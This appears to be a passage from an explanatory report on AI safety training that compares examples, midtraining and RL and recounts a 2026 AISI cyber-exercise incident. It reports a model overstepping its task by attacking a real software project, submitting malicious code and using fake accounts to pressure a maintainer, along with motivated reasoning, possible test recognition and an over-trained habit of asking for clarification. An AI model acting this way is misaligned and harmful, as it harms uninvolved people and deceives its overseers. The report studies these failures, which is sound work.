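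In this study, examples were the more reliable method. Fine-tuning on conversations helped on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. Midtraining eventually helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning, without a significant loss of general ability. But the researchers first spent many weeks getting no benefit from it, and early versions often made the model much less capable.

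The team also found that a model could learn to describe its traits before it learned to act on them. The first midtrained versions recalled the values in the documents better than before but did not reliably show them in conversation, so a developer who tested only recall would have been too optimistic about how the model behaved.

Good examples can also teach an unintended lesson. To encourage appropriate caution, the team generated conversations in which the model asked for more information when a request was unclear. Each conversation was reasonable, but there were so many that the model learned to ask for clarification every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A household robot could likewise learn to treat every warm cup as a hot iron, and written examples do not remove this risk.

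Tests of tool use can also mislead by making a less capable model look safer. Some of the team's early models had lost the ability to use tools because the new training data contained no tool use. Such a model may fail to send a threatening email simply because it can't send email.

### Comparing instruction with RL

These studies mostly compare different kinds of supervised training, so they provide little evidence on whether instruction works better than RL. A model trained on thoughtful answers and a model trained on documents are both learning to predict text. The poor result in Kutasov and colleagues' first experiment, 15%, came from copying examples, not from RL.

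The researchers mention that the same dilemmas had similar effects in RL when the rewards favored suitable behavior. They mainly used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it let them try many datasets quickly. If the effects are similar under both methods, the content of the training data may matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. OpenAI's beneficial-RL study also found that rewarding good character in a small share of conversations improved behavior on many unrelated tests.

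In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, too, RL influenced the models more than the documents did. Although the RL tasks contained no safety training, the models' behavior improved during RL on every conversation test except the one about blackmail. Practice in careful reasoning might explain this, but the experiment did not test that. The improvement is evidence against any simple claim that RL damages what a model has learned about safety.

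None of these studies made a fair comparison of the methods. Such a comparison would teach the same piece of knowledge about a danger to three copies of one model, using an explanation for one, examples for another and rewards for acting safely for the third. It would then test all three on a danger that was missing from their training, including pretraining. The studies' tests involved blackmail, sabotage, deception and broken rules, which human writing discusses at length. The results are therefore evidence about how to make a model use information from its training, and only weak evidence about dangers that nobody has described.

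Kutasov and colleagues also stress that their methods don't replace good RL. They don't expect an explanation of honesty to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. Instruction can influence what a model learns from a reward, but a bad enough reward may still teach the wrong behavior.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have memorised it. But a model might still notice that a story about an engineer with a convenient secret looks artificial. OpenAI's researchers did not control for this, and they warn that documents about AI safety might make models better at recognising tests rather than safer.

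### When a model knows better

An accident during a test in July 2026 showed how far a model's actions can depart from its stated judgment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to find a piece of data on a simulated network. The model instead attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

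Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in its reasoning, so it may have made an honest mistake that better information would correct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without an internet connection. The researchers took the summary the model used to keep track of its work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

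With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it kept attacking just as often. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every run. The model could use this knowledge to answer a question but did not use it to choose an action.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, but this was a large drop. The facts alone, which should have given the model a reason to stop, had no effect. This suggests that a clear prohibition is worth having even when a model already seems to understand the harm. It doesn't show that rules work better than reasons in general, because the rule was added to the facts and nobody had trained the model on either.

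Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

### Why the knowledge did not change the action

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favoring conclusions that let it carry on with its task. For example, it found signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI system, though a human using such an assistant would leave the same signs. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable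 models from the same company, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

This resembles the robot that convinces itself that a quick touch won't melt its fingers, and the Qwen models that reinterpreted their safety rules. Better explanations greatly reduced that behavior in the Qwen models and might also help here, but Li and colleagues studied much smaller models in much simpler situations.

The models often attacked without explicitly reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. Asking a question draws attention to the harm, and nobody asks one during a long and difficult task, which may be why the models' answers were so much better than their actions.

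The institute's researchers suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. Kutasov and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. If this is right, developers need to teach safe behavior in the kind of work the model will do, and RL on long tasks is one way to do so. But the same kind of RL could be part of the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they had little direct evidence because they could not examine the training process.

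Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely agrees about the problem, attributing this incident and three others to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

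Newer models behaved better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver the code, but that may not reflect good judgment. Its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

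The newer Claude models usually gave harm or the limits of their task as the reason for stopping, which is more reassuring. But they also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The institute's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that has learned to respect other people's property and a model that has learned to recognise tests would both have stopped.
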